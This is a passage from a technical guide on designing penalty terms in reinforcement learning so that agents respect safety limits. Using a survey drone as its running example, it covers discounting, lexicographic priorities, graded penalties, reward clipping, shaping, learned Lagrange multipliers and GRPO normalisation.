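The first two rows show again that a per-second penalty hardly distinguishes frequent short violations from rare long ones. The last two rows have the same probability, but their discounted counts differ by a factor of more than 200. A drone might follow the last pattern if a weakening battery made it slower to recover from gusts. This drone would satisfy a cap of 0.01 on the discounted count, although nearly half of its flights break the limit. Even a drone that breaks the limit for one second on every flight would satisfy the cap if it does so after about 7 minutes and 40 seconds.

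Discounting also gives the learner a reason to postpone violations. Massiani and colleagues show that if failure ends the run, its discounted risk is γ raised to the time of failure. With w = 500, the penalty is 500 for an immediate failure and about 25 for a failure after five minutes. The smaller penalty would be reasonable if runs stopped at random with a 1% chance each second, because only one run in 20 would last five minutes. But a survey flight that always takes ten minutes is not cut short at random, so discounting gives too little weight to failures late in the flight.

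A strict enough cap on the discounted count limits the probability of a violation. To guarantee at most 1% over ten minutes with γ = 0.99, the cap has to be about 0.000024, because a violation in the last second is discounted to 0.24% of its full size. This cap is far too strict for violations early in the flight. Leaving the cost undiscounted, or giving it a γ closer to 1, is simpler. A constrained formulation allows this because it totals the cost separately, whereas a penalised reward applies the same γ to the penalty and the rest of the reward.

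To penalize the probability of a violation itself, the designer can apply w only at the first violation of each flight. The drone's state must then include a flag that records whether it has already broken the limit, like the one So and colleagues add to their system's state. A single penalty has the same fault as the entry penalty, because once it has been applied, it gives the drone no further incentive to climb. Adding a smaller penalty for every second below the limit can correct this.

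### Infinite penalties and strict priorities

If a designer sets the penalty w to infinity to avoid trading any safety for return, every policy that carries some risk scores minus infinity. The learner then has no basis for choosing between the low route, with its 2% risk, and the high route, with its 0.1% risk. If the drone can stay on the ground without any risk, that becomes the only acceptable policy.

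By contrast, at every finite w above 526, however large, the high route is strictly better than the other two. As w grows, task return affects the optimal policy less and less, until it matters only in choosing between equally safe policies. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same effect in an algorithm that adjusts the safety weight separately for each starting state. For states from which no policy is safe, this weight grows towards infinity and the task value stops affecting the policy.

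#### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

A designer can impose such a priority directly. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, rank several rewards by importance. The learner maximises the first reward and uses the second only to choose among policies that are equally good on the first. If the first reward is −1 for a violation, the learner puts minimising risk ahead of the task.

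Strict priority can give up a lot of return for very little safety. Suppose the drone has a fourth route, a long detour with a return of 20 and a risk of 0.09%. Under strict priority, the drone would choose the detour over the high route, giving up 70 units of return to reduce the risk by 0.01 percentage points. A penalty would lead to the same choice only if w were above 700,000.

In practice, the algorithms of Skalse and colleagues include a small tolerance, τ. In each state, the value-based version keeps every action whose safety value is within τ of the best and picks the one with the highest task value. If the drone chooses its route with a tolerance of 0.75 percentage points, it accepts any risk up to 0.84% and picks the middle route. Because the tolerance caps risk at a set amount above the lowest attainable risk, it can lead to a route that no fixed weight can.

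Skalse and colleagues recommend the approach when a designer wants a policy to be as safe as possible but doesn't know what level of safety is attainable. A fixed cap of 0.05% would rule out all four routes. But the tolerance τ can add up over many decisions. Skalse and colleagues prove that the learner's long-run loss on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), which is 100τ when γ is 0.99. Guaranteeing the exact priority ordering requires τ to be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which a designer generally can't know in advance.

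Their experiments compared these methods with algorithms for constrained problems. In a grid world with unsafe squares, where 10% of moves went in a random direction, the value-based version was the safest method but earned no reward. Strict priority for safety would produce this result if the safest policy is to keep away from the hazards and never reach the goal. Two other lexicographic methods, which adjust the policy directly, were about as safe as two of the constrained algorithms and earned the most reward.

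In a simulated road junction with dense traffic, every method had about as many collisions as a car that acted at random. The lexicographic methods still increased their task reward, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. This is a doubtful advantage for a safety requirement, because someone watching the reward rise could miss that the learner has made no progress on collisions.

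#### Absolute rules under uncertainty

Moral philosophers have a similar problem with absolute rules, which forbid some kinds of act whatever the consequences. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways to apply such a rule to an act that might break it. The first is to forbid any act that has some chance of breaking the rule, which forbids almost everything, just as an infinite penalty does. The second is to forbid only acts that are certain to break the rule, so the rule almost never applies. The third is to forbid an act when its probability of breaking the rule exceeds a threshold.

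*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raises an objection to thresholds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop a skier is to shoot. The rule allows killing a deliberate attacker but forbids killing someone unaware of the danger. Suppose each skier has an independent 4% chance of being unaware, and an act is permissible if the chance that it kills someone unaware is below 5%. Shooting either skier is then permissible, but the chance that at least one is unaware is 7.84%. Killing both with one bullet would therefore be forbidden, even though killing them with two would be allowed.

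A cap on risk per flight has the same weakness. Two flights on the middle route each have a risk of 0.8% and meet the 1% cap, but one long flight that covers the same ground has a risk of 1.6% and exceeds it. Across a hundred flights at 0.8% each, the chance of at least one violation is 55%.

Applying the threshold to the whole series of acts doesn't help much. Huemer considers a court system that convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the threshold. Over millions of trials, that system would still almost certainly punish an innocent person, so a threshold on the whole series would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice. Likewise, a 1% cap on the total risk of a hundred flights allows each flight a risk of only 0.01%, and none of the drone's four routes is that safe.

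Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply separately to each person whose rights are at stake. Both skiers may then be shot, because neither faces more than a 4% chance of being wronged. Huemer objects that this can make a risk permissible just because it is spread over many people. With a 10% threshold, the rule forbids a wartime attack with a 10.1% chance of killing one innocent person, but permits destroying one of ten cities picked at random, because each resident faces a 10% risk.

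Another reply is to keep strict priority but ignore very small probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls plain lexicographic priority "implausibly fanatical" and notes that Lee-Stronach proposed this correction in 2018. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) also says that absolute rules can give enough guidance under risk if people ignore small enough chances of breaking them. If the drone's designer ignores risks of up to 0.1%, the high route and the detour count as equally safe, and the drone takes the high route because its return is higher. But the cut-off is itself a threshold, and the ignored risk adds up to a 9.5% chance of at least one violation over a hundred flights on the high route.

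Huemer's own solution gives the rule a large but finite weight W, so a probability p of breaking it counts as p × W. This has the same form as the indicator penalty. The scores of separate flights add up, so if two independent flights are each worth their risk, flying both is too, whether they count as one act or two.

A finite weight can also work almost like an absolute rule if the benefits it is weighed against are bounded. In the encyclopedia's example, the value of saving lives can never exceed 100, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved justifies a certain killing, but a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10%. For the drone, w = 1,000 has the same effect, because no route returns more than 100. At that weight, the high route scores 89, the middle route 85 and the low route 80.

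## Training on a large step penalty and on graded versions of it

The formulas for the penalty weight describe optimal policies, but training may not find one. A learner changes its policy a little at a time, using a limited sample of flights. It gets no information from an indicator penalty until the drone crosses the threshold, and then it gets a single large number. A designer can replace the step with a *graded penalty*, which grows as the drone approaches or passes the threshold, but most graded penalties also change the optimal flying height.

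### No warning before the first violation

Even a learner that has often flown at 31 metres can't know that 29 metres is different until it has been there.

*Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) tested an extreme case in which the collision penalty never applied during training, because a filter corrected the simulated ship's commands to prevent collisions. After a million training steps, the researchers switched the filter off and ran each agent in 100 random environments with fixed obstacles. An agent trained with no other penalty got through 23% of them without a collision. Adding a penalty for each filter intervention raised this to 94%. A graded penalty for collision risk, based on the ship's laser sensors, worked better than the filter penalty and was enough by itself.

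Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, compared the two kinds of penalty on a simulated wheeled robot that drives to goals among obstacles. One version of the robot received a fixed penalty for each collision. For the other, the designers wrote rules such as "do not drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead". When a rule covered the robot's situation, the software sampled similar situations, and the penalty was the share of them in which the current policy would break the rule. The table gives the results in an unfamiliar environment, averaged over the best policies from ten training runs.

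| Penalty | Goals reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Fixed, for each collision | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| Graded | 7.7 | 17.9 |

The fixed penalty also gave less consistent results. Its collision cost had a standard deviation of 8.3 between runs, compared with 1.2 for the graded penalty. But the graded penalty contains the designers' knowledge of what is risky, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of that knowledge from the benefit of grading.

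*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports a more complete failure in preliminary runs with a simulated robot arm that reaches for a goal among pillars. When collisions ended the episode and the reward had no graded term, the collision rate rose to 100%. The paper treats this as a failure to learn, and avoids it by letting the arm pass through the pillars with a penalty of 0.2 per step. An incentive to crash early may have contributed, because the reward subtracts the distance to the goal at every step until the episode ends.

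### Large, rare penalties

The weight needed to deter a rare violation makes returns very noisy. In an earlier example, a shortcut under a power line raises the return by 2 and breaks the limit on 0.1% of flights, so w must exceed 2,000. At w = 4,000, the average penalty for taking the shortcut is 4, which outweighs the gain of 2. But the penalty is 4,000 on one flight in a thousand and zero on the others, which gives a standard deviation of 126. Estimating the average penalty with a standard error of 1 therefore takes about 16,000 flights. After 1,000 flights, there is a 37% chance that no violation has occurred, in which case the shortcut still looks better by 2. Raising w doesn't help, because it doesn't make violations more frequent.

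Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured the effect of penalty size in their lava grid world. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 per step, and a random move replaces its chosen one 25% of the time. They tried penalties from 0 to 5 for entering the lava, trained for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs. The final policy ended up in the lava more often when the penalty was small, and the agent took longer to settle on a policy when it was large. The penalty that their method learns gave a good balance between avoiding lava and training quickly. They plot training times on a normalised scale, so the results don't show how much longer training took with large penalties.

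Noise can probably explain the slower learning. This agent stores a separate value for every square and move, so neural network errors can't be the cause. The agent shifts each estimate a tenth of the way towards each new outcome. If it has four possible moves, a sensible move beside the lava still leads into the lava about 6% of the time. With a penalty of 5, the estimate for that move fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.28, nearly three times the reward lost per move. With a penalty of 1, the standard deviation is about 0.06, so the agent can tell a short route from a long one much sooner.

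A penalty that is too large can also worsen performance on the task. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) varied the collision penalty for simulated pedestrians. The pedestrians reached their destinations reliably with a penalty of about 0.05, and navigated worse with larger or smaller ones.

In an extreme case, a drone might crash on most of its early flights and learn to stay on the ground. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) guards against the same problem in a simulated boat. The collision penalty is 2,000 before weighting, and a boat that stood still in a safe place would otherwise earn zero, so the designers subtract a constant from the reward on every step.

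Another precaution is to introduce the safety penalty late. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (2026), Carvell, De Ath and colleagues first trained a simulated controller for 2 million steps to guide two aircraft along their routes. They then added a penalty for letting the aircraft get too close and trained for another 30 million steps.

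### Reward clipping

Some algorithms clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which removes most of the designer's control over w. The best known is the deep Q-network (DQN), which trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that DQN clips rewards because scores differ so much between Atari games, and that clipping prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones.

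For the drone at 25 metres, w = 5 gives a reward of −4.25, which clipping raises to −1. A weight of 5,000 also gives −1, so the effective penalty is 1.75 in both cases. Under the per-step rule this does little harm, because 1.75 per second is still far more than the 0.30 that the drone can gain by flying lower. The effect is much worse when the designer applies w once per flight. In the windy valley, the high route was best for any w above 526. With clipping, the low route's 2% risk lowers the expected return by at most 0.04 units, so the drone takes that route whatever the weight.

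*Trial without Error* (2017) encountered this limit when it trained agents in three Atari games to avoid events defined as catastrophic. In two of the games, the penalty was larger than the best return the agent could earn. In the third, Space Invaders, the agent used DQN with clipped rewards, which made a penalty that large impossible.

Clipping rewards can also change what the agent learns to do even when there is no penalty. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if all non-zero rewards are larger than 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it gets a reward instead of its total reward.

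Turning off reward clipping without changing anything else can stop an agent from learning. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on 57 Atari games. Its median score was about 60% of human performance with clipping and close to 0% without. PopArt, a method that continually rescales the learner's targets to a standard size, reached 110% with clipping and 101% without. The reason is that the size of network updates varies widely between games. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) had already found that the typical size varied by more than six orders of magnitude without clipping, almost four with clipping, and less than two with PopArt.

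These results concern differences in scale between games, and rescaling solves only part of the drone's problem. For the shortcut with w = 4,000, dividing by the standard deviation of 126 reduces the penalty to about 32 and the gain from 2 to 0.016. Their ratio is correct, but the violation is as rare as before and the task reward is now tiny.

### Forgetting what a violation costs

A learner that successfully avoids violations stops collecting examples of them. DQN trains on a store of recent experience, and once the last violation drops out, nothing keeps the network's value estimate for violations low.

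Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues demonstrated this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), using a game much like the drone's task. A player earns more reward the higher it stands on a hill, but if it goes too far, it falls off and the episode ends. DQN quickly learned to stay on the hill, but with further training its policy collapsed into always walking uphill, and it fell again. Training more often on stored falls did not help.

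The only penalty for falling in the game is the loss of future reward, so the game does not show whether a large penalty would have prevented the collapse. The Pong experiment in *Trial without Error* suggests that it would not have. The catastrophe in that experiment was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and the penalty exceeded the best possible return by 46. The agent learned to avoid the area most of the time, but its catastrophe rate settled at a low, nonzero level.

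To find out why, the researchers counted how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe while a separate program blocked each attempt. They varied whether the agent kept learning and whether it chose its actions at random or always took the most probable one.

| | Random choice | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|
| Still learning | 0.012 per episode | 0.079 per episode |
| Learning switched off | 0.003 per episode | 0 |

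Switching off learning reduced the attempts, but removing the randomness while the agent was still learning did not. In an agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. A designer should therefore stop training before testing a policy, and deploy exactly the version that passed the test.

Lipton and colleagues' own remedy is a second network, the *fear model*, which predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. They train it on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states so that it doesn't forget the dangerous ones. They then multiply its prediction by a weight λ and subtract the result from the learner's value targets. In the hill game, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 episodes. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents with a fear model scored higher than DQN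 but lost lives about as often.

The fear model has to predict failure early enough for the agent to recover. In a task where a cart balances a pole, a model that covered only the last five steps before failure sometimes detected the danger too late, so Lipton and colleagues used 20 steps. Predicting failure this far ahead is the learned counterpart of penalising the drone when it enters an unrecoverable state.

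They also prove that the fear penalty reduces reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. With task rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward per step falls by at most λε, where ε is the probability that the best policy is in the zone. The survey drone's best policy cruises at 30 metres, one step away from a violation, so ε is close to 1 and the bound allows a loss of nearly λ per step.

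### Entropy regularisation and residual risk

Entropy regularisation, which rewards random actions, keeps a policy away from the limit. But Massiani and colleagues also prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that it changes what a finite penalty can guarantee.

With the entropy bonus, the optimal policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(q/α). Here q is the action's value, including future bonuses, and α, the *temperature*, sets the size of the bonus. If an unsafe action has a value Δ below that of the best safe action, then

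P(unsafe action) ≤ e^(−Δ/α)

A larger penalty increases Δ and so reduces the probability of an action that leads out of the safe set, but no finite penalty makes it zero. The designer can only choose a small δ and make the penalty large enough that no such action has a probability above δ.

At α = 0.2, a gap of Δ = 1.4 is enough for δ = 0.001, and a gap of 2.8 is enough for δ = 0.000001. Over a ten-minute flight with one unsafe action available each second, the chance of taking at least one is 45% at δ = 0.001 and 0.06% at δ = 0.000001. The gap needed for a given δ is proportional to α, so a designer who raises the temperature has to raise the penalty too.

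The trained drone can always take the policy's most probable action instead of choosing randomly. This version of the policy, called its *mode*, is completely safe above some finite penalty. Engineers often deploy the mode, and Massiani and colleagues used it in their robustness tests. In one test, they trained a simulated one-legged hopper with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states such as falling. Higher temperatures made the hopper more resistant to disturbances but slowed its gait, and some policies made it stand still. The safety proof covers systems with deterministic dynamics and finitely many states and actions, so it does not guarantee safety for a drone in gusty air.

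### Shapes for a graded penalty

The table compares the step penalty with four graded ones. The linear and quadratic penalties start at 50 metres and, like the exponential one, reach 5 at the limit. The logarithmic barrier grows without bound as the drone approaches 30 metres. The last column gives the best cruising height, where the task reward minus the penalty is highest.

| Penalty | Formula | 60 m | 40 m | 31 m | 29 m | Best height |
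|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 5 · 1[h < 30] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 30 m |
| Linear ramp | 5 · max(0, (50 − h)/20) | 0 | 2.50 | 4.75 | 5.25 | 50 m |
| Quadratic | 5 · max(0, (50 − h)/20)² | 0 | 1.25 | 4.51 | 5.51 | 49.6 m |
| Exponential | 5 · e^(−(h − 30)/5) | 0.01 | 0.68 | 4.09 | 6.11 | 53 m |
| Logarithmic barrier | −0.1 · ln((h − 30)/70) | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.42 | Infinite | 40 m |

All four graded penalties give the learner information before it reaches the limit. At 40 metres, descending one more metre increases the task reward by 0.01. It also adds about 0.25 to the linear and quadratic penalties and 0.15 to the exponential one, but leaves the step penalty unchanged.

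The step penalty marks the limit much more clearly than the linear and quadratic penalties do. Going from 31 metres to 29 adds 5 to the step penalty, but only 0.5 to the linear one and 1 to the quadratic one. Those two penalties protect the limit by keeping the drone far from it, and they hardly distinguish a flight that respects the limit from one that breaks it. The barrier penalty distinguishes such flights most sharply, but a learner can't train on an infinite number, so the designer has to cap it.

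The early signal also distorts permitted flight. The operator allows cruising at 30 metres, which would earn a return of 70. With the linear ramp, the drone cruises at 50 metres and earns 50, exactly as it would if the designer had moved the threshold of the step penalty to 50 metres.

Reducing the weight doesn't reliably fix this. With the linear ramp, the best height is 50 metres as long as w is above 0.2, because the penalty outweighs the task reward at every height below that. Once w falls below 0.2, the best height drops straight to the ground. With the quadratic penalty, the best height is 50 − 2/w, so a weight of 0.1 puts it at exactly 30 metres, but only for this task reward. If the designer later doubles the reward for flying low, the drone cruises at 10 metres.

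#### Exact and inexact penalties

A penalty is *exact* if some finite weight makes the best penalised policy the same as the best constrained one. For a cruising drone in still air, the step penalty is exact once w exceeds 0.30. A ramp that starts at the limit, k · max(0, 30 − h), is exact once k exceeds 0.01, because each metre below the limit then adds more penalty than reward.

The squared version, k · max(0, 30 − h)², is inexact. Just below 30 metres it is almost flat, while the task reward rises by 0.01 per metre of descent, so a small enough violation always increases the total reward. The best height is 30 − 0.005/k metres, which is 10 centimetres too low at k = 0.05 and 1 millimetre too low at k = 5. A squared penalty therefore needs a margin, like the one for angle of attack in the F-16 controller.

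The logarithmic barrier is inexact in the other direction. With a coefficient μ in place of 0.1, the best height is 30 + 100μ metres, so the drone always stays above the limit and loses a little task reward.

A designer can combine an exact step with a ramp above the limit. If the ramp rises by less than 0.01 per metre, 30 metres remains the best height, but descending towards the limit still increases the reward. A ramp steep enough to discourage the descent also raises the best cruising height. Every penalty that depends only on current height has this trade-off.

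### Graded penalties in flight

Seong and Shim (2023), in *TempFuser*, used a graded altitude penalty to train a simulated F-16 for dogfights. It starts at 1,000 feet (305 metres) and is meant to keep the aircraft above 250 feet (76 metres), where the episode ends. In terms of altitude z in feet and vertical speed v, which is negative in a descent, the term is

r_alt = 15 · [k · min(0, (z − 1000)/750)]³

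k = 0.5 − 0.5 · min(0, v/v_max)

The factor k is 0.5 in level flight or a climb and rises to 1 at the fastest descent. The formula cubes k, so the penalty for the fastest descent is eight times the penalty for level flight at the same altitude.

| Altitude | Level flight or climb | Fastest descent |
|---|---|---|
| 900 ft | −0.004 | −0.04 |
| 625 ft | −0.23 | −1.9 |
| 335 ft | −1.3 | −10.5 |
| 250 ft | −1.9 | −15 |

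This shape distorts permitted flight much less than the linear ramp. The penalty is almost zero for the first hundred feet, and an aircraft that has to fly low can reduce it by levelling off. The penalty depends on both height and descent rate, like the speed-dependent indicator, but does not involve calculating a stopping distance.

In one pursuit at just over the speed of sound, the trained aircraft came down to 102 metres (335 feet). Flying that low makes sense under the reward, because the penalty for level flight at that height is 1.3 per step, while having the opponent within the aircraft's effective firing range adds 5. Even at 250 feet, the penalty for level flight is less than 2, so the end of the episode probably does more than the graded term to keep the aircraft above the floor. Seong and Shim's comparisons vary the neural network and not the reward, so they don't measure what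 the altitude term contributed.

In air traffic control, the distance that a graded penalty creates may be intended. Carvell and colleagues criticise earlier work that penalised only actual losses of separation, because an agent can then make decisions that a human controller would judge extremely unsafe. Controllers have to ensure that aircraft will stay apart even without further instructions. Their penalty therefore includes the factor e^(−(s/5)²), where s is the smallest separation, in nautical miles, that the system predicts if the aircraft keep their current headings.

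In the example shown, the two aircraft stayed at least 18 nautical miles apart, against a required minimum of 5. The penalty doesn't fully explain such a wide gap, because the factor is 0.37 at 5 miles, 0.02 at 10, and practically zero by 18. Part of the extra distance may come from the routes or from imperfect training.

*Learning Speed Adaptation for Flight in Clutter* (2024) argues for penalizing the collision itself. A drone can hit an obstacle because its sensors respond late or because it fails to follow its planned path. A penalty on the crash reflects all such causes, while a penalty on distance reflects only what the designer thought was dangerous. The paper still adds a graded stage to the reward for surroundings that its rules classify as dangerous, to stop the policy from accelerating for immediate reward. It reports that the two-stage reward made learning efficient.

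### Potential-based shaping

A designer can give the learner an early signal without moving the best height by rewarding changes in height instead of height itself. Nangue Tasse and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell for *reward shaping* that speeds up learning but keeps the same optimal policy. The designer chooses a function Φ of the state, called the *potential*, and adds the following to the reward on each step from state s to state s′:

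F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a flight, the terms cancel in pairs. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. This leaves only −Φ(s₀) and a last term that discounting reduces to zero in an endless flight. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

For the drone, Φ can be the negative of the linear ramp, which makes it 0 at 50 metres, −2.5 at 40 and −5 at 30. Dropping from 50 metres to 30 in one second gives F = −4.95, so the drone is penalised immediately. Cruising at 30 metres then gives 0.05 per second, and the discounted sum of these rewards is 4.95. This exactly cancels the penalty for descending, so 30 metres is still the best height. The ordinary ramp would instead subtract 5 every second at 30 metres.

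This works only under certain conditions:

- The shaping term must use the learner's own discount factor. With γ = 1 in the formula and 0.99 in the learner, cruising at 30 metres would earn nothing back.
- The potential must be finite, which excludes an uncapped logarithmic barrier.
- When an episode really ends, the potential of the final state must be zero. Otherwise a drone that finishes its survey at 30 metres never recovers the rest of what it lost, and has a reason to finish higher up or later.
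- The algorithm must not clip the result. If it raises the total reward for the one-second drop from −4.45 to −1 but leaves the later rewards of 0.05 alone, the drone gains 3.45 by diving.

Because the potential is zero at the end of an episode, a drone that crashes from 5 metres, where Φ is −11.25, receives +11.25 from the shaping term on its last step. This cancels what the shaping term subtracted during the descent, so it is not a mistake, and any crash penalty still applies in full.

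*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* uses an *artificial potential field*, which is different from potential-based shaping despite the similar name. The method subtracts the field's value from the reward at every step, as an ordinary graded penalty does, so it can change the optimal policy. Its purpose is to create extra clearance.

Potential-based shaping doesn't create clearance or correct a weight that is too small. If w = 0.1 makes flying at 10 metres optimal, it remains optimal with any potential, and the shaping may just help the learner find that policy sooner.

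## Weighting several penalties by hand or by target rates

Most machines have several limits to respect, and each one needs its own penalty weight. Roy and colleagues tested how well hand-set weights cope with this in a simulated arena, where an agent had to reach a goal. The agent also had to look at a marker for 90% of the time, stay out of lava for 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy for 99% of the time. The reward had one indicator penalty for each requirement:

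R = r_task − w₁ · 1[not looking] − w₂ · 1[in lava] − w₃ · 1[out of energy]

Each penalty weight was given seven values, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the task reward, and an agent was trained for 3 million steps on every combination.

| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many of those with weights from 0.1 to 2 |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
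| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The two successful pairs of weights were 0.10 with 2.0, and 0.25 with 1.0. If three of the seven values had worked for each weight regardless of the other weights, 9 of the 49 pairs and 27 of the 343 triples would have succeeded.

The interaction between weights may not explain the whole shortfall. Avoiding lava interferes with the task much more than looking at a marker does, and Roy and colleagues didn't search the lava weight alone. Training was also short. The agents that later met five requirements with a different method trained for 10 million steps, so some of the 343 combinations might have worked with more time.

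### Why hand-set weights interact

Suppose the survey drone must also stay out of a no-fly zone around a farmhouse and keep its battery above 10%. It loses w_zone for every second in the zone and w_battery for every second with a low battery, and it can choose between three flights.

| Flight | Task return | Seconds in the zone | Seconds with a low battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the zone | 90 | 20 | 0 |
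| Around the zone | 88 | 0 | 15 |
| Around the zone, skipping the last field | 60 | 0 | 0 |

With w_zone at zero, the drone flies straight through the zone and its battery never runs low, so the battery penalty looks unnecessary. If the designer then sets w_zone to 2 and w_battery to 0.5, the drone flies around the zone, but the detour causes a new violation because it leaves the drone with a low battery for 15 seconds. The drone skips the last field only if w_zone is above 1.5 and w_battery is above 1.87.

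Weights that are each reasonable alone can also be too high together. Suppose a grounded drone earns nothing, gusts make some violations unavoidable, and each of three penalties reduces the drone's reward by an average of 0.3 per second. At 30 metres the drone earns 0.70 per second before penalties, so flying is worthwhile with any two of them. With all three, it loses 0.2 per second and would do better to stay on the ground.

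For some tasks, a designer can calculate a set of weights that works. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, consider episodes that end when the system reaches a target, breaks a limit or runs out of time. Let B be the reward for reaching the target, w the penalty for breaking a limit and m the price of each unit of fuel. If a policy known to be safe never needs more than F units, their conditions are

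w > B and m < B/F

with no discounting and no other reward terms. That safe policy then always has a positive return. Running out of time can't return more than zero, and breaking a limit returns less than zero even if the system reaches the target on the same step. With B = 10 and F = 200, for example, w must be above 10 and m below 0.05. The result assumes dynamics without noise, and Ni and colleagues have to solve two simpler training problems first to find F.

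### Stating a rate and learning the weight

Roy and colleagues propose that the designer state how often each event may happen and that the weights be learned during training. They take the indicators out of the reward and treat them as separate costs. An indicator's average over a batch of steps is a rate, so the designer can set a target for it directly, such as 1%. A reasonable total is harder to choose for other kinds of cost, and Roy and colleagues mention earlier work that had to train an unconstrained agent first to find one.

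With a target rate d_k for each event k, the problem becomes

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of: expected return − Σ λ_k (rate_k − d_k)

Each λ_k is a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between improving the policy, with the current multipliers as penalty weights, and adjusting each multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured rate − target rate))

Here η is a step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation. The multiplier rises while the system exceeds its allowance and can fall once the system is well within it.

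Suppose the operator allows the drone to spend 1% of its seconds below 30 metres. The multiplier starts at 0 and η is 20.

| Update | Share of seconds too low | Difference from target | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | +0.11 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 6% | +0.05 | 3.20 |
| 3 | 2.5% | +0.015 | 3.50 |
| 4 | 0.5% | −0.005 | 3.40 |
| 5 | 0.2% | −0.008 | 3.24 |

In the earlier example with gusts of 2 metres, a fixed weight of 0.75 gave a violation rate of 1%, so the multiplier has overshot. It kept rising during the first three updates even though the drone was already improving and mostly needed more training.

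The multiplier also falls much more slowly than it rises. The measured rate can be up to 99 percentage points above the target but only 1 point below it, so one update can raise λ by up to 19.8 but lower it by at most 0.2. Lowering it from 3.24 to 0.75 takes at least 13 more updates. Until then, the drone flies about a metre higher than it needs to.

Roy and colleagues found that the multipliers overshot significantly when they were updated very often, using many samples from earlier versions of the policy. In the arena, they therefore updated the multipliers only once every 2,000 steps, using data from the latest 2,000 steps. They also trained separate networks to estimate the value of the task reward and of each cost, so a change in λ doesn't suddenly change what any network has to predict.

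#### Normalised multipliers

If the agent takes a long time to discover how to meet a requirement, the multiplier can grow very large and cause destructively large policy updates. Roy and colleagues prevent this by making all the weights, including the weight on the task reward, add up to 1:

λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a) + Σ exp(z_j))

Here a is a constant, training adjusts the numbers z_k, and the task reward gets the remaining weight. For the drone, the penalty weight goes from 0.75 to 0.43 and the reward weight from 1 to 0.57. A single requirement can still dominate if its weight approaches 1, but the overall size of the updates stays bounded.

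To test this, they required the agent never to touch the ground, an impossible requirement, and replaced it with an achievable one after 7.5 million steps. The ordinary multiplier grew throughout the impossible phase, and the value estimates diverged and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable with normalised multipliers.

#### Making success a requirement

With normalised multipliers, the agent solved the task under each of five requirements separately: the original three, a speed limit and a limit on jumping. With all five together, it met the requirements but never learned to reach the goal. The multipliers had left almost no weight on the task reward, and the agent could not get to a better policy without first going through policies that broke the requirements.

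Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. They used the multiplier for this requirement as the weight on the task reward whenever it exceeded the leftover weight. The agent then learned the task and met all five behavioural requirements within 10 million steps. The 343-run grid search took about a billion steps in total and found no good policy for three requirements.

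The method also worked with four requirements in a larger game world with buildings and uneven terrain, where training took up to 50 million steps and the target success rate was 80%. The designer still has to choose rates the agent can achieve at the same time. If the rates conflict, at least one multiplier will keep rising, which Ramirez and colleagues note is a useful warning sign.

### Group normalisation

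Some training methods rescale the rewards before using them, which can undo the designer's choice of weights. A common one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers use mainly to train language models. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task and scores each attempt relative to the others:

score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Scoring each attempt against its group's mean and standard deviation avoids training a separate network to estimate values, but it can cancel out the size of a penalty. Suppose eight attempts earn the same task reward, and one of them breaks a limit and receives a penalty of w. The group mean falls by w/8, and the standard deviation is w√(1/8 × 7/8), or about 0.33w. The violating attempt is 0.875w below the mean, so its score is about −2.65 whether w is 1 or 1,000.

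The score depends instead on how many attempts break the limit. If four of the eight do, each of those four scores −1. If all eight do, they all score zero, so the learner gets no signal to stop breaking the limit.

When the task rewards differ, w does matter, but a large w can outweigh the task reward. Suppose four of the eight attempts succeed at a task worth 1, and one of those four breaks the limit.

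| Attempt | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 1,000 |
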